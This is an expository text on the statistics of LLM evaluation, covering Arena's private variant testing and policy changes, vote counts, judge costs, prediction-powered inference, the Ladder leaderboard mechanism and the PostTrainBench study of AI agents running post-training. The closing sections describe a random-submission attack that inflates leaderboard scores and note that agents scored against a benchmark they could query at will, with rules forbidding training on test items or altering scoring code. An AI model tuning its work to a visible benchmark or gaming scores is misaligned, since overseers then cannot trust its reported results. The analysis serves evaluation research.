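| 10 | 1.54 | 15 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 points | 14 points |

Singh and colleagues approximate the expected maximum with √(2 ln N), which is somewhat too large at these values. For 50 copies and 3,000 votes, they get a 17.7-point gain. Arena ran its own simulation, starting from real votes, and got about 11 points. The two sides therefore largely agree on the size of this effect.

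A 15-point gain raises a model's chance of beating an equally rated opponent only from 50% to 52%. At the top of the leaderboard, it can still move a model up several places, since 26 points separated first place from tenth in November 2026. In an ICLR 2026 paper, Huang, Shen and colleagues found that removing 0.003% of the votes, or 30 in a million, could change which model came first. They searched for the votes whose removal mattered most, so this is a worst case, but it shows how small the gap between the leading models can be.

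This kind of gain does not carry over to new votes, because the chosen copy is no more likely than the others to be lucky again. If Arena scored the model only on votes cast after its release, the expected error would be zero. If it pools old and new votes, the error shrinks gradually as new votes are added. With 1,200 old votes and 2,000 new ones, the best of ten copies keeps about 6 points of its 15-point gain, and with 20,000 new votes it keeps less than 1.

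Gemini 4 Carbon led the text ranking by 7 points in late November 2026, after 4,255 votes. If 1,200 of those votes came from a private test in which it scored highest of ten equally good variants, then by the same calculation about 4 points of its score would be due to luck. There is no evidence that Google selected the model this way. Such a test would no longer matter for Claude Opus 4.6's score, which is based on more than 84,000 votes.

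### When the variants really differ

Developers usually test variants with different training data or settings, so some are better than others. Suppose the true Arena strengths of ten variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each score has a standard error of 10. The observed scores have a standard deviation of √(20² + 10²), or 22.4 points, and the best of the ten scores on average 34.4 points above the developer's average. Real differences make up 400/500, or 80%, of the variance, so on average 27.5 of the 34.4 points are real and 6.9 are luck. If the best variant is scored again with new votes, its lead falls to 27.5 points on average.

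A competitor who can test only one variant doesn't get this advantage. Even if its typical variant is 20 points stronger than the first developer's, it will score about 7 points lower once luck no longer affects the scores. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, a weaker family of models overtakes a stronger one because only the weaker family's developer can choose among several private variants.

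The study also simulates the gain from testing different numbers of variants, but reports the result inconsistently. A summary at the start of one section puts the gain at about 100 points for 10 variants, while the main text and the appendix put it at about 50 points for 20. The second result fits the study's formula, which gives 51 points for 20 variants if their true strengths have a standard deviation of 20. To gain 100 points from 10 variants, the standard deviation would have to be more than twice as large. The 100 is probably left over from an earlier version, since Arena's reply criticizes a simulated gain of that size. The conference abstract doesn't give a number for the gain.

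*Feedback on Figure 7* sets out Arena's technical objections to the simulation. The simulation drew scores from normal distributions and took the highest, without simulating any votes, so the gain depended entirely on the variance the researchers had chosen. Arena also objects that the simulation combines gains from luck, which fresh votes remove, with gains from real differences between variants. It doesn't consider gains from real differences a bias, because it thinks a benchmark should help developers find their best model.

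According to the current text of the study, the researchers generate individual battles and fit the Bradley-Terry model to them. This answers the objection about votes, but the spread in true strength is still an assumption. Only the developers and Arena have the private scores that could show how much real variants differ.

Arena also objects, correctly, that a developer who finds and releases a variant that people like better has improved its product. But part of the gain may be specific to Arena. Suppose half of the variance in the variants' true Arena strength comes from qualities that most users value, and the other half from features that appeal mainly to Arena's voters. Only about 14 of the 27.5 real points would then carry over to other users.

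Singh and colleagues give some reasons to expect such a difference. Arena's users include many developers, who like to ask puzzles such as how many times a letter occurs in a word. The site also limited prompts to 12,000 characters, which excludes many requests about long documents. A public sample of 33,000 conversations contains dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. A company that sells software for summarizing contracts could easily prefer a different one of the ten variants.

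A team that tests privately can limit both problems. If it chooses a variant using one set of votes and estimates its strength only from later votes, luck in the first set won't inflate the estimate. It can then compare the winner with the runner-up on requests from its own users to learn whether the rest of the gain carries over to them.

### Two tests on the live site

To measure the effect on real voters, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, in March 2025, without telling Arena they were identical. They also submitted two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B. Both were final candidates for release, and each did slightly better than the other on some benchmarks.

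| Test | Lower score | Higher score | Models ranked in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copies, 8B | 1052 (+21/−22) | 1069 (+19/−23) | 4 |
| Different versions, 32B | 1059 (+18/−23) | 1097 (+29/−25) | 9 |

The 17-point gap between the identical copies is within the expected error. If the intervals have the usual 95% coverage, the standard error is about 11 points for each copy and about 15 for the difference between them. Identical copies would then differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time. Arena made the same objection, though with slightly different numbers (1069 ±27 and 1054 +18/−22), and complained that the researchers had left out error bars it had given them. The current text of the study includes those error bars.

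The result still supports the narrower claim that any two copies of a model will receive different scores, and that publishing the higher one moves the model up the ranking. Four models scored between the two copies, so a developer could have gained about four places by luck. A few thousand more votes for each copy would probably have brought the scores closer together.

The 38-point gap between the two versions of the larger model is harder to explain by chance. The standard error of the difference is about 17 points, so two equally strong models would score this far apart only about 3% of the time. The researchers call the scores the extremes of the range they observed, which suggests that the true gap is smaller.

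After allowing for error, we would expect a gap of this size between variants whose true strengths have a standard deviation of about 24 points. This is close to the 20 assumed above, but one pair is very little evidence. Two candidates from another company could differ much more or hardly at all.

### Unequal access to votes and prompts

Private testing also gives developers data. A developer that hosts its own model receives every prompt that Arena sends to that model, so more variants bring in more prompts. Cohere's share of the prompts rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three. Developers whose models run on another company's servers often depend on public data or on a sample from Arena, which at the time gave developers up to 20% of the votes on their models.

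How often Arena shows a model matters as well. For each developer, Singh and colleagues took the highest share of one day's battles that any of its models reached:

| Developer | Highest share of a day's battles |
|---|---|
| Google | 34% |
| OpenAI | 34% |
| xAI | 22% |
| Meta | 18% |
| Reka | 3% |

These shares come from small samples. OpenAI's is from 28 February 2025, when its newly released GPT-4.5 appeared in 34 of the 100 battles collected that day. The measure also has the bias that the study criticizes in private testing. It takes the maximum over all of a developer's models and days, so a developer with more models is more likely to have a high value by chance. This bias can't explain a tenfold difference between Google and Reka, but smaller gaps in the table may mean little.

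Arena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, because this improves the site for users. According to its policy, the regression reweights battles so that uneven sampling doesn't bias the scores. Even if the reweighting works perfectly, a model that appears more often still gets a more precise score, and its developer receives more data.

Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Arena disputed the study's separate figure of 8.8% for open-source models and counted 40.9% for all open models. Most of this disagreement comes from definitions. The study counts a model as open source only if its licence is permissive, and puts models with more restrictive licences, such as Llama, in the open-weight group. The two groups add up to 38.5%, close to Arena's count.

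The study also found that Arena had stopped showing most of its older models. In March and April 2025, 205 of the 243 public models averaged ten battles or fewer, while Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. This affected 89% of open-source models, 88% of open-weight models and 80% of proprietary ones. The difference between the groups is modest, but the missing notices left the record incomplete.

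Removing models can distort the ranking if users' prompts change afterwards. Non-English prompts rose from 23.9% of the total in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A model that is good at Russian but was removed in 2023 would keep a score based mostly on English prompts. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, removing one model halfway through changed the order of the others. Bradley-Terry scores also become unreliable if two groups of models are never compared, directly or through shared opponents. Singh and colleagues show that these distortions are possible, but not that they made Arena's ranking wrong.

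### Training on Arena data

To measure how much extra Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of a 7B model from Cohere's Command family for the same number of steps, changing only the share of training examples that came from Arena battles. The rest came from Cohere's collection of instructions, translations, maths and code. They then compared each version with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on Arena-Hard, with GPT-4o as the judge.

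| Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, and nearly three-quarters of the gain was present when Arena data made up 30% of the training mix. A developer can therefore benefit without devoting most of its training to Arena data. The researchers consider the gain a conservative estimate because they trained only these three versions and didn't tune any settings.

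The study's first abstract described this as a relative gain of up to 112% "on the arena distribution". Arena objected that Arena-Hard uses no human votes, so the experiment can't show a gain of that size on Arena itself. The conference abstract says the gain is on Arena-Hard. Arena-Hard's developers report that its rankings closely match Arena's, but that doesn't guarantee the same gain with human voters.

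Singh and colleagues interpret the flat MMLU scores as a sign that the gain is specific to Arena, but the scores are limited evidence for this. MMLU tests whether a model can pick the right option in an exam, and there is little reason to expect practice with chat requests to improve that. The model may have become better at conversation in general. Chat requests from another source, such as a company's own support messages, would have been a better check. If the win rate had risen there too, that would have suggested that the model learned something broadly useful from the Arena data.

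The Arena examples also differ from Cohere's in subject, language and style, and perhaps in the quality of the answers, so familiarity with typical Arena requests is only one possible reason for the gain.

Separate data suggests that familiarity with past prompts could help on the live site. Removing duplicates within each month cut the number of prompts Cohere received from Arena by 20% on average. Of the December 2024 prompts, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025, and about 9% had at least a close match. A developer with last month's prompts would therefore have seen a noticeable share of this month's test. Arena has limited the votes on very common prompts since July 2025, which should reduce the advantage from exact repeats.

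### Arena's rules since the dispute

Arena denied having an unstated policy and pointed out that on 1 March 2024 it had published its rules for testing unreleased models. Willison (2024) quoted them that April, so the practice was public. But the quoted passage says only that developers can test unreleased models anonymously, and doesn't mention testing many variants of one model. In its reply, Arena promised to state explicitly that every developer may do this, which suggests that the old wording wasn't clear enough.

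Arena also denied favouring large laboratories. It said that any developer can submit as many variants as the site has room for, and that large companies submit more because they build more models. It added that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues' crawl found six unreleased Cohere models, including two in the vision ranking. The crawl may have missed the others, or Arena may have tested them after it ended.

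Arena also promised to mark retired models and to label some scores provisional. If a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, the released model's score would be provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes. Previously, Arena had published a score after 2,000 votes, including those cast before the release.

LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, in a mid-2025 version that Arena has since replaced, explicitly allows developers to test several variants. It announces a public list of retired models from 15 June 2025 and promises to publish every vote behind the ranking from 1 July. By September 2025, LMArena (2025) was marking the score of any model with anonymous pre-release votes as preliminary until the model had "enough" new votes. This practice covers more models than the promised rule, because it applies even if a developer tested only one variant, but it is vaguer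 because "enough" replaces the number 2,000.

The April 2026 policy addresses the Maverick problem more directly. A developer can have a model listed shortly before its official release, but only if it confirms in writing that the public will get the identical model. Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if the released version differs. The developer must also keep the model available to Arena for at least 30 days.

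Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, an undated and apparently newer version, keeps these rules. The table compares this version with what Singh and colleagues asked for.

| Recommendation | Arena's current rule |
|---|---|
| Ban the withdrawal of scores | Developers can withdraw unreleased models, but nobody can stop a test of a public one |
| Set a limit on private variants | Developers can test several, as far as capacity allows |
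| Publish every variant's score | Arena shares private results only with the developer |
| Show models with uncertain scores more often | Public models usually have equal chances, with some adjustments |
| Retire open and proprietary models in proportion | Arena decides, and lists the models it retires |

Arena has therefore dealt with most of the luck in a published score, and with the risk that the score belongs to a different model. It still lets developers choose among private variants. In its June 2025 post, LMArena called it "a positive thing" when private testing helps developers optimize for people's preferences.

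Private testing is common. About two years after the site opened, LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counted more than 300 tests of unreleased models, compared with more than 400 public models. According to Wikipedia's *Arena (AI platform)*, later examples include OpenAI's GPT-5, which appeared as "summit", and a Google image model that became known by its alias, Nano Banana. The 2026 rules don't require anyone to disclose how many variants a developer tried, so a reader of the current ranking can't tell whether a model was its developer's only candidate or the best of several.

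### Selection and intent

The Particle.news summary *LM Arena Defends Chatbot Arena Benchmark Amid Transparency Concerns* says that Meta published only its best variant's score. The crawl shows that Meta tested many variants and that their scores stayed private, but without those scores it can't confirm that the published variant scored highest. It may have, or Meta may have chosen it partly for other reasons, such as its results on safety tests.

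Singh and colleagues go further in their conclusion, referring to the "apparent willful participation" of leading laboratories in gaming the scores. Their circumstantial evidence includes the rankings of November 2024, when Google took first place on the 14th, OpenAI took it on the 20th, and Google regained it on the 21st with another version. They consider this sequence unlikely unless Google was testing several variants in parallel, but a company may do that simply to find out which one people prefer. According to Particle.news, Arena's co-founder Ion Stoica rejected the study's claims, and Google DeepMind disputed some of its numbers.

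The statements about Maverick are better evidence of Meta's intent than the number of variants. Arena described the submitted model as customized for human preference, and Meta said it had optimized the model for chat. Most post-training aims at human preference to some degree, so such tuning alone isn't misconduct. Advertising one model with another model's score was misleading, but the statements don't show whether Meta meant to mislead people or described its launch badly.

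The evidence about Arena's motives is also incomplete. Large companies ran far more private tests than small ones, and Cohere learned about the option only through its own submissions. Some smaller developers probably didn't know they could test several variants, but the study names no developer that asked for more tests and was refused. To find out whether a company selected its model by score, someone would need the private scores and a record of how the company chose. Arena has the scores and could publish them without the developers' names, which would at least show how much the variants differ and how often developers release the top scorer.

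## What a reliable comparison costs

The best reward model in Frick and colleagues' experiment added 38 Arena points. A gain of this size is worth having, but it changes the outcome of only about five comparisons in a hundred, so a team needs many comparisons to distinguish it from chance.

### Votes needed for a given gain

Suppose people compare answers from an old and a new version of a model, and the new version's true win rate is p. The number of votes needed is about

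n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / (p − 0.5)².

The 0.25 is the variance of a single vote when the two versions are nearly equal. The 1.96 limits the risk of announcing a difference between equally good versions to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the team an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of this size. The formula assumes independent votes and no ties.

| Gap in Arena points | Win rate of the better version | Votes needed |
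|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64.0% | 100 |
| 50 | 57.1% | 380 |
| 20 | 52.9% | 2,400 |
| 10 | 51.4% | 9,500 |
| 5 | 50.7% | 38,000 |

These figures are for direct battles between the two versions. On Arena, each version usually meets other models instead, so each score has its own error. Establishing a 10-point gap then takes about 19,000 votes per version, or four times as many votes in total as with direct battles.

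Real votes are also less informative than the formula assumes. If a third of them are ties and the team drops those, it has to collect 50% more votes. Fifty votes from one enthusiast provide less information than one vote each from 50 people.

Arena's smaller rankings show the effect of having too few votes. In October 2026, the top model in its maths ranking had a statistical range from 1st to 29th place (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*). On average, each of the top five models had 27 possible ranks.

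### Pairing and repeated calls

A judge's win rate on a fixed list of prompts also has sampling error. Near 50%, the standard error for n prompts is 50/√n percentage points, which is about 1.8 for AlpacaEval's 805 prompts and 2.2 for Arena-Hard's 500. AlpacaEval's standard error is somewhat smaller in practice because the benchmark averages the judge's probabilities instead of counting wins and losses.

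A post-training team usually wants to compare two variants that have each been tested against the baseline. If the errors in their scores were independent, the standard error of the difference would be 2.5 points on AlpacaEval and 3.2 on Arena-Hard. The team would then have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 7 points on AlpacaEval or 9 on Arena-Hard.

The errors are correlated, though, because both variants answer the same prompts. Suppose both beat the baseline on 300 AlpacaEval prompts and both lose on another 300. The new variant alone wins on 115, and the old one alone on 90. The new variant's win rate is 3.1 points higher. A paired analysis uses the difference on each prompt, which is zero for the 600 prompts with the same result, and the standard error falls from 2.5 points to 1.8. Doubling the number of prompts would reduce it by about as much, but a paired analysis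 only requires the team to keep the verdict for each prompt. Even so, the 3.1-point difference isn't significant at the 5% level.

Judging the same pair repeatedly usually helps less than adding prompts. If two runs of a judge disagree on 8% of prompts, the highest rate in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, variation between calls accounts for about 16% of the variance and the choice of prompts for the rest. Even unlimited calls per prompt would then reduce AlpacaEval's standard error only from 1.8 points to 1.6.

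Repeating the judgment helps more when the judge marks answers from 1 to 10. In Lail and Markham's test, averaging eight marks from GPT-5.4 raised the success rate from 71.7% to 81.5%, at five times the cost. Most of the gain came with the first three marks. Much of it probably comes from breaking ties, since the test counts a tie as an error. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini reached 79.2% with eight marks, at only 1.2 times the cost of a single GPT-5.4 mark.

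### Prices of judge and human labels

The next table uses the 2026 fees that Lail and Markham list and an assumed 1,500 tokens of input (the instruction, the prompt and two answers) and 300 tokens of output per call. It counts two calls for each pair, one for each order of the answers.

| Judge | Fee per million tokens, input / output | 805 prompts | 9,500 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $3.00 / $15.00 | $14 | $171 |
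| GPT-5.4 | $2.50 / $15.00 | $13 | $157 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1.00 / $5.00 | $5 | $57 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $0.75 / $4.50 | $4 | $47 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | $0.20 / $1.25 | $1 | $13 |

A judge that reasons at length costs more because output tokens are priced higher than input tokens. Prices have fallen a lot, however. *JudgeLM* (2023) reports a cost of about $4,000 for 100,000 judgments from GPT-4, or 4 cents each. A GPT-5.4 call in the table costs 0.8 cents.

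The price of a human label depends on the rater's pay and the time a comparison takes. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) uses illustrative prices of $5 per human judgment and 1 cent or less per judge call. If a crowd worker earns $20 an hour and spends three minutes on a comparison, the label costs $1 before any platform fee. If an expert charges $100 an hour and needs 15 minutes to check both answers, it costs $25. At these assumed rates, detecting a 50-point gap costs about $380 with crowd workers and $9,500 with experts. Detecting a 10-point gap costs $9,500 with crowd workers and nearly $240,000 with experts.

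Expert labels are also hard to extend to later models. *EuroExec* (2026), which had experts evaluate language models on executive decisions, points out that a second group of experts would give different numbers. An organisation loses access to its original experts over time, so adding a newer model can mean repeating the whole study.

### Why more judge calls don't remove bias

With judge calls this cheap, a team may be tempted to settle a close result by buying more of them. That reduces only part of the error. The expected squared error of a win rate is

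bias² + variance / n,

and a larger n shrinks only the second term. Suppose two versions are equally good, but the judge likes the new one's formatting and would prefer it 53% of the time. With 805 prompts, the result is about 53% ± 3.5, and the team would rightly remain unsure. With 80,500 prompts it is 53% ± 0.35, and the team would be confident of a gain that doesn't exist. Biases can be much larger than this. In Li and colleagues' comparison of two copies of Mistral 7B, replacing one judge with another moved the result by 18 points.

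Bias can change the order of variants only if it affects some more than others, but it often does. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove an extreme case in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. The judge's own answers serve as the key to a test of yes-or-no questions. Several models answer correctly wherever the judge does, and also on some questions that the judge gets wrong. Each of those extra correct answers counts as an error, so the judge ranks the models in the reverse of their true order.

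High agreement with people doesn't rule out such failures. If a judge agrees with people on 85% of comparisons, its win rates can be up to 15 points too high or too low. In the worst case, it can rank two models wrongly even when their true win rates differ by almost 30 points. Actual biases are probably much smaller, but we can't tell that from the agreement rate alone.

### Correcting judge labels with human ones

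A team can measure the judge's bias on a small random sample and subtract it. This is the idea of prediction-powered inference, a statistical method from 2023:

estimate = judge's win rate on many comparisons + (human win rate − judge's win rate on a few comparisons that both have labelled).

Suppose a judge compares two versions on 10,000 prompts and prefers the new one 58% of the time. On another 500 prompts, the team collects both a human and a judge verdict:

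| | Judge prefers new | Judge prefers old |
|---|---|---|
| **Person prefers new** | 210 | 55 |
| **Person prefers old** | 75 | 160 |

People prefer the new version in 265 of these cases (53%), and the judge picks it in 285 (57%). The judge overstates the new version's win rate by 4 points, so the corrected estimate is 54%. The team can make this correction without knowing whether length, formatting or something else caused the bias.

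The estimate is now unbiased, but no more precise than the human votes alone. Its standard error is 2.3 points, compared with 2.2 for the 500 human votes. The correction is noisy because people and the judge disagree on 130 of the 500 prompts.

The usual solution is a weighted average, with weight λ on the corrected estimate and 1 − λ on the human win rate. The λ that minimizes the variance is

λ = covariance of human and judge verdicts / [(1 + n/N) × variance of judge verdicts],

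where n is the number of comparisons with both labels and N the number with only a judge label. Here λ is 0.46, the estimate is 53.5%, and the standard error falls to 2.0 points. The judge has saved the team about 140 human votes. At Saha and colleagues' illustrative prices, roughly $100 of judge calls replaces $700 of human labels.

### The limit on savings

However many judge labels the team buys, each human label can do the work of at most

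1 / (1 − ρ²)

human labels, where ρ is the correlation between human and judge verdicts. Dorner and colleagues show that no unbiased method can do better with yes-or-no labels, provided that the team picks the human-labelled cases at random and the method ignores what the prompts are about.

When two versions are about equally good and the judge favours neither, ρ is twice the agreement rate minus 1. This gives:

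| Agreement between judge and people | Human labels that one label can replace |
|---|---|
| 68% | 1.15 |
| 74% | 1.3 |
| 85% | 1.96 |
| 90% | 2.8 |
| 95% | 5.3 |

In Frick and colleagues' sample, GPT-4o agreed with 68% of Arena votes. Even with unlimited calls, a judge with that agreement rate adds the equivalent of only 15% more human votes.

The main theorem in Dorner and colleagues' paper covers judges that are no better than the model they evaluate. It assumes that the judge agrees with the true score at least half the time, but no more often than the model gives a good answer. Under these conditions, ρ² is at most 0.5, so the judge can at most halve the number of human labels needed.

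For example, a model might answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly while the judge misclassifies 100 of its answers. If the judge misses 50 errors and flags 50 correct answers as wrong, only half of its 100 flags are right, and each human label is worth 1.25 labels used without the judge. If the judge instead catches all 100 errors but also flags 100 correct answers, the value rises to 1.8, still below 2. The gain is small because the model makes so few errors that the judge's mistakes obscure them.

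The theorem assumes judging is about as hard as answering. When judging is easier, the limit on how far a judge can reduce the need for human labels is higher. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model it evaluates could reduce the number of labels needed to a quarter. Dorner and colleagues also prove a version for judges that give probabilities instead of firm verdicts.

However, the theorem's condition doesn't hold for a comparison of two similar variants, because the score is a win rate near 50% and any useful judge agrees with people more often than that. The general limit of 1/(1 − ρ²) still applies, so a judge can save more than half of the labels only if it agrees with people more than about 85% of the time.

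In practice, savings above half are rare. With GPT-4 as the judge on MT-Bench, the best possible saving stayed below half for every model. On MMLU, with the judge's answers as the answer key, the best possible saving exceeded half only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It also slightly exceeded half for Llama 3 70B when Llama 3.1 405B's answer probabilities were used instead of its firm answers.

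### Newer ways to spend a labelling budget

A single correlation can hide large differences between prompts. A judge might agree with people about maths and disagree about jokes, and the two can cancel out. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, construct a case in which the best λ (the weight given to the predictions) is zero, although many of the predictions are informative. Their method uses predictions only in the region where they help. It applies the same filter to cases with and without human labels, which keeps the estimate unbiased. In their example, a simple filter reduces the variance by up to 16%.

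Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, put limits on the judge's error rates instead. They want to know what share θ of a model's answers is unsafe. If the judge detects a share TPR of the unsafe answers and wrongly flags a share FPR of the safe ones, then

share of answers flagged = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × θ.

Suppose the judge flags 14% of answers and detects 80% of unsafe ones. If it wrongly flags 5% of safe answers, 12% of all answers are unsafe, but if it wrongly flags 8%, only 8.3% are. A small error in the false positive rate therefore makes a large difference to the estimated share of unsafe answers when such answers are rare.

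Shen and colleagues estimate all three quantities together, but let TPR and FPR vary only within 75% intervals computed from the human-labelled answers. On tests with toxic comments and unsafe answers, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with existing methods. Setting separate limits for answers on which the judge was more or less confident raised the reduction to about 30% when human labels were scarce, roughly what 40% more labels would achieve. If the limits are wrong, they add a bias that more data won't remove. The method is therefore most useful with few human labels.

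Saha and colleagues study how to distribute repeated judge calls when some answers get nearly the same mark each time and others get widely varying marks. Their algorithm, ROBIN-HOOD, first has the judge mark every answer about 20 times, then gives each further call to the answer with the least certain average. They tested it on 1,000 answers with two small judges and four criteria, and measured the error for the worst-estimated answer. They report that it reaches the same error as even distribution with about half the calls. In their results, 50,000 calls with ROBIN-HOOD matched or beat 100,000 evenly distributed calls in four of the eight tests, and gave errors 6% to 22% larger in the other four. One poorly chosen setting removed almost all the advantage.

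Fifty calls per answer may be reasonable when individual marks matter, such as when choosing training pairs. For an overall win rate, the team would do better to use those calls on new prompts. The algorithm estimates the judge's average mark, so any bias in that average remains.

A platform can save human votes by showing closely matched or new models more often, but an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit then gives those pairs extra influence on the ranking. Sargent and colleagues correct this by dividing each vote's contribution by the probability that the platform would show that pair. They then add judge predictions, with a separate weight for each pair of models. In large samples, the result is at least as precise as the same method with human votes alone. Their method cut evaluation costs by up to 53% in synthetic tests. These savings can come from choosing cheaper models more often as well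 as from using the judge, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the limit on human labels. Unless the judge is perfect, the platform has to keep choosing some pairs at random.

### Choosing each experiment by the last score

The sample sizes above apply only if the team chose its variants before seeing any scores. In practice, the team tries a change, keeps it if the win rate rises, and builds the next variant on it. Some of the changes it keeps are real improvements, and others just happen to suit these 805 prompts. Over many rounds, these choices fit the model to the test set, even though it never trains on it.

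*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studies this problem in machine-learning competitions, where entrants can submit answers to a hidden test many times. An attacker who knows nothing about the subject can submit k lists of random yes-or-no answers, keep those that score no worse than chance, and combine them by majority vote on each question. With 1,000 submissions and 4,000 questions, the combined list would score about 61% on the leaderboard but only 50% on new questions. The false gain is proportional to √(k/n), where n is the number of test questions.

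A post-training team wouldn't do this deliberately, but a program that keeps every change with a higher score also accumulates small, lucky gains.

### The Ladder mechanism

Blum and Hardt's remedy limits how much each submission reveals. The leaderboard stores the best score so far and a step size η, and handles each new submission as follows:

- If the new score beats the best one by more than η, the leaderboard publishes it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
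- Otherwise, the leaderboard returns the old best score.

An entrant therefore learns nothing from small differences and can't build on them. With a suitable η, the gap between the published score and the true quality of the best submission so far is, with high probability, at most of the order of

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3).

Blum and Hardt also prove that no mechanism can guarantee an error smaller than the order of √(log k / n). With 805 prompts, going from 100 submissions to 10,000 makes the possible error of an ordinary leaderboard ten times larger but increases the Ladder's bound by only 12%.

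The slow growth is more useful than the bound itself. For 5,000 submissions and 805 prompts, the expression equals 0.27, or 27 percentage points, which is far too loose to separate two variants. Typical errors should be much smaller, since the bound is a worst-case guarantee.

A practical version of the Ladder doesn't require the team to choose η. Instead, a new submission has to beat the best one by at least one standard error of the paired difference. This version showed only a small bias under an attack adapted to exploit it. Blum and Hardt also applied it to 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle photo-rating competition, and the ranking barely changed. The original leaderboard had shown little overfitting. They suggest that people who only check whether a new attempt clearly beats their best one are in effect already following the Ladder's rule.

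### A loop of thousands of runs

An automated loop could follow the same rule, but with 805 prompts it would still accept many useless changes. In the paired example above, the standard error was 1.8 points, so a new variant must score at least 1.8 points higher to pass. A variant with no real improvement passes its first comparison 16% of the time, and one with a real gain of half a point passes 24% of the time. If one change in ten brings such a gain and the others bring nothing, about six out of seven accepted changes are useless. Each lucky pass raises the score to beat, which makes further lucky passes rarer but also makes it harder for real improvements to pass.

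The Ladder also can't prevent the best of many variants from scoring too high by luck. Among 5,000 equally good variants with independent errors, the best score on 805 prompts would be about 6.5 points too high. Reducing this error to one point would take about 34,000 prompts. With GPT-5.4 judging each pair of responses in both orders, that would cost around $560 per run, or $2.8 million for 5,000 runs.

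Testing in two stages is much cheaper. Judging all 5,000 variants on 805 prompts costs about $66,000, and retesting the best 100 on 34,000 new prompts adds $56,000. The new prompts must not be used to develop the variants.

Running experiments in parallel can weaken the Ladder's protection. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. 100 parallel searches that each had their own Ladder and shared their results could need 100 times as many prompts, an increase that using a single Ladder for all of them avoids.

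Testing on new prompts shows which gains were luck, but a variant that exploits the judge's bias will do well on those prompts too. Detecting such a variant requires human votes, and the team needs fewer of them if it checks several changes together. Confirming five gains of 10 Arena points separately takes about 47,500 votes in total. If the gains add up to 50 points, comparing the final model with the original takes about 380.

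## AI agents that run post-training experiments themselves

AI agents already run post-training experiments in automated loops, though for tens or hundreds of trials rather than thousands. The agent proposes a change to the training data, the reward or the method, writes the code, trains a model, and uses the score to choose its next change.

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes one such session, in which Claude Opus 4.5 had ten hours to teach Google's pretrained Gemma-3-4B to write Python functions. The agent first found that the model solved none of 20 test problems. It then looked for training data online, wrote a filter to keep test problems out of it, and began fine-tuning on about 203,000 examples. The run hit a time limit after nearly six hours, when it was 38% complete. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, and the model scored 28.7%. With 30,000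 examples, the model scored 37.3%. No person intervened, and the agent's model cost $4.62 in fees.

### Ten hours on one processor

PostTrainBench gives an agent a pretrained model, a target benchmark, ten hours on one Nvidia H100 processor and full internet access, but no starter code or training data. The agent may not train on the test questions, alter the scoring code or submit a model that it didn't fine-tune from the one provided. The 28 tasks pair each of four pretrained models, of up to four billion parameters, with each of seven benchmarks.

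Programs score five of the benchmarks, and GPT-5-mini judges the other two. It compares creative writing with a small Qwen3 model's answers and grades health advice against a list of criteria. The table gives averages over the four pretrained models, and the last column is for the developers' own instruction-tuned versions.

| Benchmark | Untrained | Untrained, examples in prompt | Trained by Opus 4.6 | Official version |
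|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| School maths | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| Graduate-level science | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| Python functions | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| Function calls | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| Creative writing (judged) | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| Health advice (judged) | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| Overall | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

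The overall score weights each benchmark by the inverse of the gap between the untrained and official models, so closing the whole gap on any one benchmark adds the same 6.2 points.

Opus 4.6, the best agent in this version of the study, tripled the untrained models' score. But untrained models scored 18.1 when the prompt included a few worked examples. Function calls, in which a model must produce a correctly formatted command for a piece of software, account for more than a third of the agent's improvement. On the other tasks, the models Opus trained did about as well as untrained models given examples. Much of the gain probably came from learning the expected answer format, which Rank and colleagues also consider the easy part of the task.

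Agents did beat the official versions in three cases. GPT-5.1 Codex Max raised Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calls, compared with 67% for Google's version. The other two cases were SmolLM3-3B on function calls (91% against 84%) and Gemma on the science questions (33% against 31%). The comparison favors the agents, because they train a separate model for each benchmark, while an official version has to handle every kind of request. The conference version of *PostTrainBench* reports 27.9% for the best agent, still far below the official versions' 51.1%.

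The agents could run the target benchmark at any time, and the final score came from that same benchmark. Rank and colleagues didn't test the trained models on anything else, so the study shows that agents can raise a score but not whether the gain holds on a measure they can't see.

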